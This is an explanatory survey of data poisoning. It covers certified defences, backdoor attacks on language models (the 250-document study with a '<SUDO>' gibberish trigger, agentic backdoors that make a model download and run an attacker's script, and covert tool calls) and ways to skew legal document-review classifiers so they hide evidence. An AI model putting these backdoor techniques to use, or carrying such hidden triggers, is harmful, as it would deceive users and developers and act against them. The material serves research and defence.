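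Sosnin and colleagues report that the earlier interval methods certified an accuracy of 0 per cent in all of these settings. So the exact method works only on datasets where the fast interval methods fail, and nobody has yet shown a method that is both tight and fast on an ordinary network.

### Treating a wide network as a support vector machine

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) avoids following the training steps. As a network's layers get wider, each parameter needs to move less during training, and the output gets closer to a linear function of the parameters. The neural tangent kernel describes this linear function. Its value for two inputs is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at those inputs with respect to the parameters, computed before training starts. In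 the limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel stays constant during training, and training with hinge loss gives the same classifier as an SVM that uses this kernel to compare examples.

An SVM's solution has to satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which attackers had already used in 2018 to design poison. A defender can make the attacker's bilevel problem manageable by writing these conditions into a mixed-integer program, which a solver then searches over the poison and the resulting classifier together. The number of training steps no longer matters, so nothing accumulates from one step to the next.

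The weak point is the approximation of a real network by an infinitely wide one. Sosnin and colleagues point out that the guarantee is certain only in the infinite-width limit, and that it covers fewer threat models than their own. For a network of ordinary width, the solver gives an exact answer about a slightly different model, and the certificate does not strictly bound the difference.

### How many labels decide one prediction

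In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied the dataset instead of the training. They asked how many labels must change before some linear classifier fits all the labels and also gives one chosen input the label the attacker wants. Their attacker knows that the model is linear, but not how the defender trains it.

They proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. It is easy to write as a mixed-integer program with one yes-or-no variable per label, but solving that program is practical only for small datasets. For larger ones, they split the data into parts, solve each part separately and add up the answers. A classifier that solves the whole problem also solves each part, so the sum never exceeds the number of flips actually needed. A separate procedure searches for an actual set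 of flips, which gives an upper bound. In tests on 15 public datasets, the average share of labels that had to be flipped could be as low as 3 per cent. In a collection of thousands of handwritten digits, changing two labels from 0 to 4 was enough to let a linear classifier read a particular 0 as a 4.

The lower bound is a certificate only for a model that fits every training label. In the hundred-point example, suppose the attacker wants a new point at x = 2 to be labelled −. A linear classifier with a constant term can do this and still fit all the labels only if the attacker changes 50 of them, because the 50 points at +1 must all have the same label. But an SVM tolerates errors, so once 26 of those 50 points are labelled −, it labels everything −, including the new point. The bound is therefore more useful for finding suspicious labels than for ruling out attacks. Gupta and colleagues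 suggest that someone who objects to a model's decision could ask for the smallest set of labels whose change would reverse it, and check whether those labels are right.

### Noise during training

The intervals widen because the defender has to track every small shift that an attacker could cause. Differential privacy instead hides such shifts in random noise. A common version clips each example's gradient, much as Abstract Gradient Training does, and adds noise to the average at every step. Its definition compares two datasets, A and B, that differ in one example. For any set S of possible results,

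P(training on A gives a result in S) ≤ e^γ × P(training on B gives a result in S) + δ

A small γ means strong privacy. (Papers on privacy usually write ε for γ, but here ε is the poisoning budget.)

Ignoring δ, each changed example can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^γ, so r changes can multiply it by at most e^(rγ). Suppose a spam filter trained with γ = 0.1 labels an email "spam" in 99 per cent of training runs and "ham" in 1 per cent. After 39 changes to the training set, the share of "ham" is at most e^3.9 per cent, or 49.4 per cent, so "spam" remains the more likely answer. With γ = 1, the certificate covers only three changes.

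The same argument limits the average error. If the error averages 2 per cent over the noise, ten changes at γ = 0.1 can raise it to at most 5.4 per cent. Ma and colleagues certified overall accuracy in this way in 2019, and Liu and colleagues extended the analysis to single predictions in 2023, as Rose and Oprea (2026) recount in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*.

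All these statements are about probabilities over the noise. A company that trains one model and uses it has drawn one result at random, and the certificate doesn't rule out a bad one. To certify the majority answer, the company has to train many models and count their answers, which requires much of the computation of an ensemble. More noise makes γ smaller but the model less accurate.

### Certificates against backdoors

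Rose and Oprea combined random samples with noise to handle a more detailed threat model. It sets separate limits on how many training examples the attacker may alter, how far each example's features may move, how far its label may change, and how far the attacker may alter the test input to trigger a backdoor. The attacker may not add or delete examples.

The defender draws a random sample of the training set, adds noise to its features and labels, and trains a model on the result. The model then classifies the test input, which also has noise added. Repeating this many times gives each class a share of the vote. The defender then has to know how much the attacker could have changed these shares.

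An f-divergence measures how different two probability distributions P and Q are. It is the average of f(P/Q) under Q, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The certificate needs an upper limit τ on the divergence between the distributions of noisy data that the defender would draw with and without the attack. It then finds the smallest lead that the winning class could have among all vote shares within τ of the observed ones. This calculation is easy because it involves only three numbers (the vote shares of the winner, the runner-up and the rest).

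Rose and Oprea find τ by pairing each sample from the clean data with the sample from the same positions in the poisoned data, then grouping the pairs by how many altered examples each contains. The limit is the average of the groups' divergences, weighted by how often each group occurs.

With f(t) = ½|t − 1|, the divergence is the total variation distance, and an attack can reduce the winner's lead by at most 2τ. In the earlier bagging example, with 100 altered digits among 60,000, about 15.4 per cent of the samples contain an altered digit. Without noise, τ is therefore 0.154, so the winner needs a lead of 31 percentage points, as before.

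Now suppose the attacker can move each altered digit by at most half the standard deviation of the noise and does not change its label. A sample containing one such digit has a divergence of only 0.197, because the noise mostly hides the change. This lowers τ to 0.031, so a lead of just over 6 points is enough. Adding a trigger of the same size to the test input raises the required lead to about 42 points, because the trigger affects every vote, while only some of the samples contain poison. This is consistent with the result on the retinal scans, where small changes to the test image did so much damage without any poison.

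These figures use one simple divergence, and others can give tighter limits. The main gain is that a defender can change the noise or the threat model without deriving a new proof, whereas earlier methods needed a separate analysis for each combination. Rose and Oprea recover several older certificates as special cases. They also report the first certificates for bagging with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise against attackers who can move a limited number of examples by a limited distance. The noise still makes each model less accurate, and the defender again needs many models.

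| Method | What the attacker may change | Models | Exact or loose | Scale shown, or what limits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval bounds | Examples in every batch, slightly or completely; deletions | Any trained by gradient steps | Loose | Final layers of a steering network; few training steps |
| Exact mixed-integer program | Examples in the whole training set | One linear layer in the tests | Exact if the solver finishes | 320 examples, 50 changed outcomes, one hour |
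| Tangent kernel | A narrower set of changes | Very wide networks | Exact only at infinite width | Difference between real and infinite width |
| Targeted label flips | Labels | Linear classifiers that fit every label | Lower and upper bounds | 15 public datasets |
| Differential privacy | Any r examples | Any trained with suitable noise | Usually loose | Accuracy lost to the noise |
| f-divergences | Features, labels and the test input, each within a limit | Any, trained many times on noisy samples | Exact in some special cases | Number of models; accuracy lost to the noise |

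## 2021 to 2026: poisoning language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns from billions or trillions of tokens, most of which the developer copies from the public web. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of examples that show how it should answer. An attacker can try to poison the data for either stage. Most of the certificates described so far help little, because a language model does not choose its answer from a fixed list.

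### Poison that never mentions its target

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) adapted the bilevel attack to text in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, presented at a conference in 2021. They wanted a model that judges film reviews to rate any sentence containing the title of a James Bond film as favourable. The obvious method is to add sentences to the training data that insult the film but are labelled favourable. With 50 of these among about 67,000 training examples, the model misjudged all 100 test sentences. But a defender who noticed the problem could find the added sentences by searching for the title.

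The researchers therefore replaced the words of each poisoned sentence one at a time. For each replacement, they simulated one training step, estimated how every possible word would affect the model's response to the title, and chose a promising one. They continued until no part of the title remained, which left near-nonsense such as "J flows brilliant is great". Fifty of these sentences still made the model misjudge 49 per cent of the test sentences. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

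Controlling generated text was harder. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments, and 150 concealed poisoned examples made nearly 20 per cent of its continuations of "Apple iPhone" negative. They also tried to find the poisoned examples by looking for improbable sentences, or for sentences that the model represented similarly to those it misclassified. Either method quickly found about half of the poisoned examples, but finding 90 per cent required reading a large part of the training set.

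### Getting text into a web-scale dataset

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues asked what it would cost an attacker to place data in the collections that developers gather from the web. Some of these collections are lists of web addresses, so whoever controls an address when a developer downloads the data also controls what the developer gets from it. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could spend about $60 to poison roughly 40,000 images (0.01 per cent) in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images.

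Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) estimated that this text would make up about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open dataset for pretraining.

Developers filter the text they collect from the web, so some of it never reaches the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, criticise earlier work for ignoring this filtering and for concentrating on sources such as Wikipedia. They studied public discussion interfaces, where anyone can add text to someone else's page, and developed a way to estimate how much of that text would survive crawling and filtering. They conclude that poisoning through these interfaces is feasible.

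Until 2025, researchers experimenting on pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more data.

### The 250-document study

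In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published a test of this assumption, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to make the best use of a computing budget. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data.

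Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, "<SUDO>", and then 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

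To measure success, they gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations, which is high when the tokens are improbable. Text is visibly damaged when perplexity rises by 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Result with 100 documents | Result with 250 or 500 |
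| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | No backdoor | Backdoor |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | No backdoor | Backdoor |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | No backdoor | Backdoor |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | No backdoor | Backdoor |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but attacking it took no more poisoned documents, and may have taken slightly fewer. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest models began to produce gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the two largest after about 100 to 125.

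Full pretraining is expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. A trigger of three invented Latin-sounding words made the model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The main exception was that each example had less effect when many were packed into the same training batch. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

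They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Here the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. For β poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of n, they fitted the formula

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, the attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples for a 50 per cent success rate when n is 1,000, and about 20 when n is 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could produce a different formula, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The weak dependence on n agrees with their other results.

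### Why clean text does not dilute the trigger

In the 2017 game, the attacker's budget ε was a fraction of the clean data. The attacker wanted the model to fail on ordinary inputs, so clean and poisoned examples pushed the same weights in opposite directions. When the attack instead relies on a trigger that never occurs in clean text, the clean examples counteract the poisoned ones much less.

Suppose a linear model has one weight for the trigger. The weight starts at zero, and each poisoned example raises it by 0.01 during training. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they do not change the weight. After 250 poisoned examples the weight is 2.5, whether the model has also been trained on a thousand clean examples or a billion. Rare words helped the attacker in the film-review experiments of 2017 for a similar reason.

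This simplified model also predicts that smaller training steps require more poison. Souly and colleagues observed this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. Reducing the step size to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success from 20 to 90. In a real network, however, clean text can gradually weaken a backdoor because the same weights serve many purposes. When the researchers continued training Pythia on clean text alone, the German backdoor slowly weakened.

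### How far the result extends

TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* reported that this small amount of corrupted data can disrupt models "regardless of their size". The broad wording came from two of the paper's authors, Davies and Gal (2025), who claimed in a notice under the same title that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume".

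The experiments show that 250 documents can make models of up to 13 billion parameters write gibberish after a trigger. Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety training. The study's harmful-request backdoor was planted during fine-tuning, so an attacker would need access to data that developers usually control more closely than web text.

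*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same objection from a security analyst's point of view. It accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but argues that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the training set themselves. Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting access to the data, and that the number of documents matters less, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

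### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Souly and colleagues ran a simplified test of whether a backdoor survives further fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, about 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30 per cent. They did not test the full fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through.

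The test favours the defender, because its examples directly contradict what the backdoor does. Ordinary safety training can contradict a backdoor that gives harmful answers, which developers expect, but not one that triggers a behaviour nobody has thought of. This explanation fits the earlier findings of Zhang and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that backdoors from pretraining survived later training if they produced gibberish, but mostly did not if they bypassed safety rules.

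In the most thorough test so far, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The attacker wanted a trigger to make the model download and run a script from the attacker's web address. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining text, then put each model through three clean stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

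They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of unusual punctuation, which the attacker has to place where the model will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on a computer at that company. The table covers models with 0.1 per cent of their pretraining text poisoned. It shows how often, after all the later training, at least one of 32 attempts at a task contained the malicious command.

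| Parameters | File path trigger | Unusual punctuation trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 4-billion-parameter model's figures for a single attempt were 50.9 and 1.8 per cent. The clean stages hardly weakened that model's file path backdoor, and its scores on ordinary tasks did not reveal the attack.

The style of the poison mattered a great deal. The results in the table come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a fake note about a software change. Imitation conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger achieved only 3.2 per cent with the file path in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model a supposed fact, which nothing in later training corrects, while the imitation conversations teach a pattern of response, which later conversations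 can overwrite. Ordinary prose is also harder for a defender to spot when filtering the data.

A share of 0.1 per cent meant about 500,000 documents in this experiment. With 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4 per cent of tasks. With 250 documents, the success rate was zero in all five combinations of model and trigger tested. The results for 2,500 and 250 documents each come from a single training run, and the documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the 2025 study. Despite these limitations, the results are the best evidence so far that some behaviours require more than 250 documents.

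Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 study as evidence that such backdoors survive later training, but the results in that study's appendix show the opposite. Their work is also not a fully independent check, because Carlini and Rando took part in both studies.

*SilentCall* (2026) tested whether the success of a fine-tuning backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. The backdoor makes a model secretly call a software tool. Across 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, success depended on the number rather than the share. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the paper's threshold of 90 per cent success, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. However, the clean data varied only fourfold in size, a much narrower range than in the 2025 study. The amount of clean data also affected how easy the attack was to notice,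 because with too little of it the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent.

These results suggest that the number of poisoned examples measures the attacker's budget better than their share of the training data does, but the number needed depends on the target behaviour, the model and how the attacker writes the documents.

### A vote against 250 documents

A fixed count of poisoned examples can be compared directly with partition certificates, which also state the attacker's budget as a number of examples. These certificates can cover at most half as many changes as there are models. A certificate against 250 insertions therefore needs at least 500 separately trained models, and nearly 1,100 if their votes split 73 to 27.

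In pretraining, dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 models gives each one 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the 13-billion-parameter model. Training 500 models of the original size at the same ratio would take 130 trillion tokens and 500 times as much computing. All 500 would also have to run to generate every token.

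### Certifying generated text

Dividing the data is more realistic in fine-tuning, where each model can start from the same pretrained network. Ghitu and Wicker extended the partition method from class labels to generated text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (February 2026). They distinguish two guarantees, each of which holds for a given prompt and up to k changes to the training set.

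An answer is stable if no permitted attack can change any of its tokens. This standard is demanding because even a harmless rewording, such as replacing "You should" with "It is best to", violates it. An answer is valid if no permitted attack can turn it into a particular harmful one, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

Suppose that 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request. Ten vote for "Sorry", nine for "I", one for "Unfortunately" and none for "Sure". An attacker who changes one vote from "Sorry" to "I" changes the winner, so the word has no stability certificate. But to make "Sure" win, the attacker has to take votes from both leading words. After six changes, "Sure" has at most six votes and one of the leading words still has at least seven. A seventh change can put "Sure" ahead, so the vote is certified against "Sure" winning for up to six changes. Ghitu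 and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, finds the minimum number of changes needed by reducing the leading words' vote counts together.

For longer answers, the models vote on one token, all continue from the winner, and vote again. The stability certificate for the whole answer is the smallest of the certificates for its tokens. An attacker within that budget cannot change the first token, so the models choose the second from the same text as they would without the attack. The attacker cannot change that token either, and the same argument applies to every later one. This is slow because every model must finish its token before any can start the next. The models can instead write several tokens each and vote on whole phrases, but small differences in wording then split the vote.

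Ghitu and Wicker tested this on preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. They divided a public dataset of answer pairs into 20 parts and trained 20 copies of each of three small language models. The table gives the share of prompts certified against nine changed examples, which is close to the maximum possible with 20 models.

| Model | First token cannot change | First token cannot become the harmful one | The same, counted over 100 prompts together |
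| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 45.5% | 54.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9.6% | 26.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 22.5% | 38.6% | 92.6% |

A run-off between the two leading tokens raised the figures in the first column to between 42 and 62 per cent. The paper's main claim, more than 90 per cent validity at nine poisoned examples, comes from the last column, where the attacker must use the same nine changes against all 100 prompts. Like other collective guarantees, this guarantee doesn't identify which prompts stay safe, so the much lower figures in the middle column are the relevant ones for someone who depends on a single answer. The method could certify about 8 or 9 tokens of text as safe for single prompts and 21 to 23 for the batch.

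The results were stronger for tool calls, in which a model chooses a piece of software to carry out a request. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small model on each. They counted every valid tool call other than the ensemble's choice as harmful. The median certificate covered 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, which is almost the maximum possible with 500 models.

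The ensemble picked the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, but running them in parallel on enough processors could reduce this to 0.3 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster but lowered its accuracy to 54 per cent and the median certificate to 163 examples.

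Ghitu and Wicker also attacked the 20-model ensembles with a published method that makes a model bring a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration, into its answers. The attacker manipulated 10 per cent of the preference data, far more than a 20-model ensemble can be certified to withstand. Voting still reduced the attack's success rate in every test. Where the attack worked best against a single model, voting cut its success rate from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent.

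The findings on counts may partly explain this. Dividing the data among 20 models leaves each part about 10 per cent poisoned, but each model trains on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. By the same reasoning, dividing a pretraining set among three models would leave each with about 83 of 250 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed in the 2025 study. Nobody has tested this, and an attacker could respond by writing three times as many documents.

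The certificates cover only the data that Ghitu and Wicker divided, which was the fine-tuning examples for the tool calls and the preference pairs for the other models. They give no protection if an attacker has already poisoned the pretraining text of the network that every ensemble member started from.

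## 2012 to 2022: poisoning in machine-assisted review of legal documents

The attackers described so far put false examples into the training data of a model that somebody else trains. In a large American lawsuit, the party that trains the model may gain from its mistakes. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, by Guha, Henderson and Zambrano of Stanford University (2022), examines how such a party could use data poisoning to hide evidence.

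Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand documents from the other in a process called discovery. An employee who sues over unpaid wages, for example, can ask for the employer's payroll records and any emails about her pay. The employer, as the producing party, must make a reasonable search and hand over the responsive documents, meaning those that fall within the request. It may withhold privileged ones, such as advice from its lawyers. The parties run most of discovery themselves, and a judge usually intervenes only when they cannot agree.

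A company may have to search millions of files. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano's book chapter *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech* cites a 2012 RAND study that found review and production could cost nearly $18,000 per gigabyte. At that rate, 100 gigabytes would cost about $1.8 million, and most of the cases in the study involved more than that amount of data. Lawyers first reduced the cost with keyword searches. Around 2010 they began to use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which a trained classifier finds the responsive documents.

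### How the classifier learns what to hand over

A typical review goes through these steps:

1. **Collection.** The producing party gathers emails and files, converts scanned pages into text, and removes files that cannot matter, such as parts of the operating system.
2. **Seed set.** Lawyers choose the first documents for training. They may draw them at random, find them with keywords, or write an artificial example of what they are looking for.
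3. **Labelling.** Lawyers read these documents and mark each one as responsive or not.
4. **Training.** The software trains a classifier, often a support vector machine or a similar model, and gives every unread document a score.
5. **Retraining.** The software selects more documents, lawyers label them, and the classifier trains again.
6. **Stopping.** The lawyers decide that further rounds are no longer worth the cost.
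7. **Validation.** The lawyers label a random sample to estimate how much the review has missed.

Simple active learning is one of the two main versions of the retraining step. The software usually selects for labelling the documents it classifies with the least confidence. Once the classifier performs well enough, it sorts all the unread documents, and the lawyers check and hand over those it marks as responsive.

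In continuous active learning, the software always presents the documents with the highest scores. Lawyers remove these from the pool, correct any mistakes, and continue until few responsive documents turn up. They assume that whatever remains is not responsive and leave it unread. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack developed a well-known version of this method.

Lawyers report the result of a review as recall and precision. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review finds, and precision is the share of documents marked responsive that are in fact responsive. Parties commonly accept a recall of 70 to 80 per cent, so an accepted review can miss 20 to 30 per cent of the responsive documents.

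### What courts accepted and what parties disputed

In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved the use of technology-assisted review (TAR) in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. The lawyers proposed keyword searches to find seed documents. Both sides then read the results, including the non-responsive ones, and agreed on a batch to add to the seed set. Guha and colleagues describe this level of cooperation as common but point out that choosing documents by hand gives either side a chance to skew the classifier.

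Judge Peck returned to the subject in 2015 in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, where the protocol required the parties to disclose even the non-responsive documents in their seed sets. Guha and colleagues note in an online collection of court protocols that both companies had to produce documents, so each had similar reasons to want openness and to fear it. Peck wrote that the contents of the seed set matter much less in continuous active learning. He also warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, because the cost of the resulting disputes could discourage parties from using it.

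*Winfield v. City of New York* came closer to an accusation of poisoning. The plaintiffs claimed that a city housing programme discriminated against minority applicants, and the court told the city to use TAR to speed up its search through millions of documents. The plaintiffs then objected that the city had improperly trained the software to recognise responsive documents. In 2017 the court examined the process in private and rejected the objection, but it ordered the city to reveal more about the training and share some non-responsive documents. The plaintiffs were objecting to the labels, and careless labelling can produce the same training set as deliberate falsification.

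Courts now usually let the producing party choose its own method. Several have refused to allow an investigation of the search without specific evidence that it failed. This standard is hard for the requesting party to meet, because the best evidence of failure would be the documents it never received.

### When the trainer is the suspect

In the 2017 game, an attacker adds a limited number of false examples, and a defender filters the data and trains the model. In discovery, one side usually controls both the training data and the training. The producing party holds the documents, its lawyers label the training examples, and its contractor runs the software. A bad model harms the requesting party, which sees only the documents that the other side hands over.

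A poisoning budget means little here, because the producing party can often choose the whole seed set. Sanitisation doesn't help if the attacker operates the filter. The attacker may know exactly which documents to hide, and can leave useful examples out of the training data as easily as add harmful ones. Guha and colleagues note that a company that is often in court accumulates labelled documents from earlier cases and could practise the attack on them.

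Such an attack would be targeted. The classifier could find almost everything else and still miss the few documents that would decide the case.

The producing party includes many people, however, and an employee might plant documents without telling the company's lawyers. Like the operator of a spam filter, the lawyers would then be training honestly on data that someone else has corrupted, and a limit on the number of planted documents would make sense again. The requesting party can also attempt an attack by pressing for seed documents that make the classifier select too many documents for production, but it has less opportunity because it does not control the software.

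A model can also miss relevant documents when no one has attacked it. These misses hurt only the requesting party, so the producing party has little incentive to find and correct them.

### Hiding 21 emails

Guha and colleagues based their examples on a real dispute in which nobody used TAR. The chip maker Qualcomm sued its competitor Broadcom for infringing a patent. Broadcom replied that Qualcomm had given up its patent rights by taking part in the Joint Video Team (JVT), a body that set an industry standard. Qualcomm denied taking part. At trial, Broadcom revealed that Qualcomm had failed to hand over 21 emails that the JVT mailing list had sent to a Qualcomm employee. New searches found thousands more relevant documents. The court sanctioned Qualcomm's lawyers, although a later ruling reversed the sanctions for unrelated reasons.

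If Qualcomm had used TAR, it could have hidden the emails by skewing the seed set. Its lawyers would have supplied emails about the patent as responsive examples and messages from other mailing lists as non-responsive ones. Every label would have been correct, but the classifier would have learned that words typical of mailing lists, such as "unsubscribe", indicate a non-responsive document, and would have given the JVT emails low scores.

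Retraining might not correct this. In simple active learning, the lawyers label the documents that the software classifies with the least confidence, and it may classify the JVT emails as not responsive with high confidence. In continuous active learning, the emails would rank near the bottom, and the lawyers might stop before reaching them.

A synthetic seed document, which lawyers write themselves as an example for the classifier, gives the attacker more control. The producing party could ask an engineer to word it so that the classifier misses certain real documents but still achieves high recall. Biggio and colleagues noted in 2012 that a spammer often cannot choose the label of a poisoned email, but here the attacker chooses both the text and the label unless the other side insists on changes.

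Drawing the seed set at random does not prevent poisoning if the attacker can change the pool. Suppose a pool of a million documents includes the 21 key emails and 100 harmless documents that mention the JVT list. A random seed set of 2,000 will probably contain none of those 100, since the expected number is 0.2. If someone makes 1,000 backup copies of each of those 100, the pool grows to 1.1 million and the expected number rises to 182, while the expected number of key emails is only 0.04. The classifier is therefore trained on about 182 documents that mention the list, all correctly labelled as non-responsive.

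An employee who expects a lawsuit could do the same with email drafts. Guha and colleagues imagine someone saving thousands of drafts that mention the "JVT mailing list" and then continue with irrelevant text. Automatic backups keep the drafts, and the company's lawyers later label them truthfully. The contractor in the spam-filter study similarly sent correctly labelled spam full of the words that a rival's bid would contain. Automatically saved drafts do get into discovery. In *Oracle v. Google*, Google accidentally handed over eight drafts of an email it had wanted to keep confidential.

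The book chapter describes a version of the attack for antitrust cases. Employees first identify phrases that the classifier treats as signs of a non-responsive document. They then save thousands of drafts that combine these phrases with "network effects", which also appears in the incriminating emails. Guha and colleagues cite the 2021 trigger-phrase attack on film-review classifiers as support, but that attack concealed its poisoned examples by leaving out the trigger, whereas anyone who searched for "network effects" would find these drafts. The chapter neither cites nor relies on the 2017 loss bound.

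The producing party can also exploit multiple requests by combining them. If Broadcom asks for documents about patent filings and about the JVT, Qualcomm might train one classifier for both. With 100,000 responsive documents on the first topic and 21 on the second, the JVT emails make up only 0.02 per cent of the responsive documents, so the classifier can miss them all with almost no increase in its overall error. Qualcomm's lawyers could make this worse by labelling every loosely related technical document as responsive. These labels would be hard to challenge because responsiveness is partly a matter of judgement.

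Guha and colleagues see something similar in an antitrust case against airlines. A control sample had suggested a precision of 58 per cent, but only 16.7 per cent of the 3.5 million documents the plaintiffs received were responsive. The producing party handed over far too much, but the figures don't show that it did so deliberately or that the classifier missed anything important.

### Altered documents and missing words

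Guha and colleagues discuss poisoning together with some methods that do not change the training examples. In one, the attacker alters the key emails, for instance by changing "Unsubscribe" to "Unsubscribw", so that a trained classifier no longer recognises them. This is evasion, like the spammer's "che4p". It becomes poisoning only if the altered emails are also used for training.

Scanned pages offer a less obvious way to alter a document. TAR software has to convert the images into text, and poor conversion can turn "JVT" into "IUT". Guha and colleagues demonstrated this with an email saved as a heavily compressed image. The conversion software skipped a line, and after a few small changes to the image, it missed almost every mention of the JVT.

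Another method works through preprocessing, the preparation of the text before training. To save computation, an engineer may keep only the 20,000 most common words and replace all others with one marker for unknown words. If "JVT" is not among them, the classifier cannot tell it from the other replaced words, however good the training examples are. The documents would show no sign of tampering, and the engineer could defend the choice as normal practice.

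### Which routes anyone has tested

Guha and colleagues present most of these attacks as thought experiments. The table shows what evidence they offer for each way of poisoning the training data.

| Route | Change to the training data | Evidence offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skewed seed set | Unrepresentative examples with correct labels | Experiments on legal review, with conflicting results |
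| Synthetic seed document | An invented example | Argument |
| Duplicates | Extra copies of harmless documents | Argument |
| Email drafts | New harmless documents containing key words | Argument, plus attacks on other text classifiers |
| One classifier for several requests | Few examples of the rarer topic | Failures in medical imaging; a legal-review simulation that found no such problem |

The evidence on seed sets comes mainly from Mahoney and colleagues, who found that the choice of seed documents affected the results, especially when responsive documents were rare or the software always selected the highest-scoring documents. They also reported an effect in continuous active learning, contrary to what Judge Peck had written in *Rio Tinto*. Guha and colleagues think whether the choice matters depends heavily on the software and the stopping rule, and they call for more experiments.

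They also ran a small simulation of simple active learning. They hid two responsive documents, an email chain from the JVT list and the notes of a JVT meeting, among 1,329 emails and questions on related technical subjects. They used the email chain as the seed, and the software then requested one label at a time. It confidently misclassified the meeting notes until about the 400th label.

Lawyers who stopped earlier would have missed the only other responsive document. But 400 labels is about 30 per cent of the collection, and reading in random order would take about 665 documents on average to reach the notes. The simulation shows that a classifier can make high-confidence errors for a long time when it starts from a single example. It did not test duplicates, planted drafts or a seed document designed to mislead.

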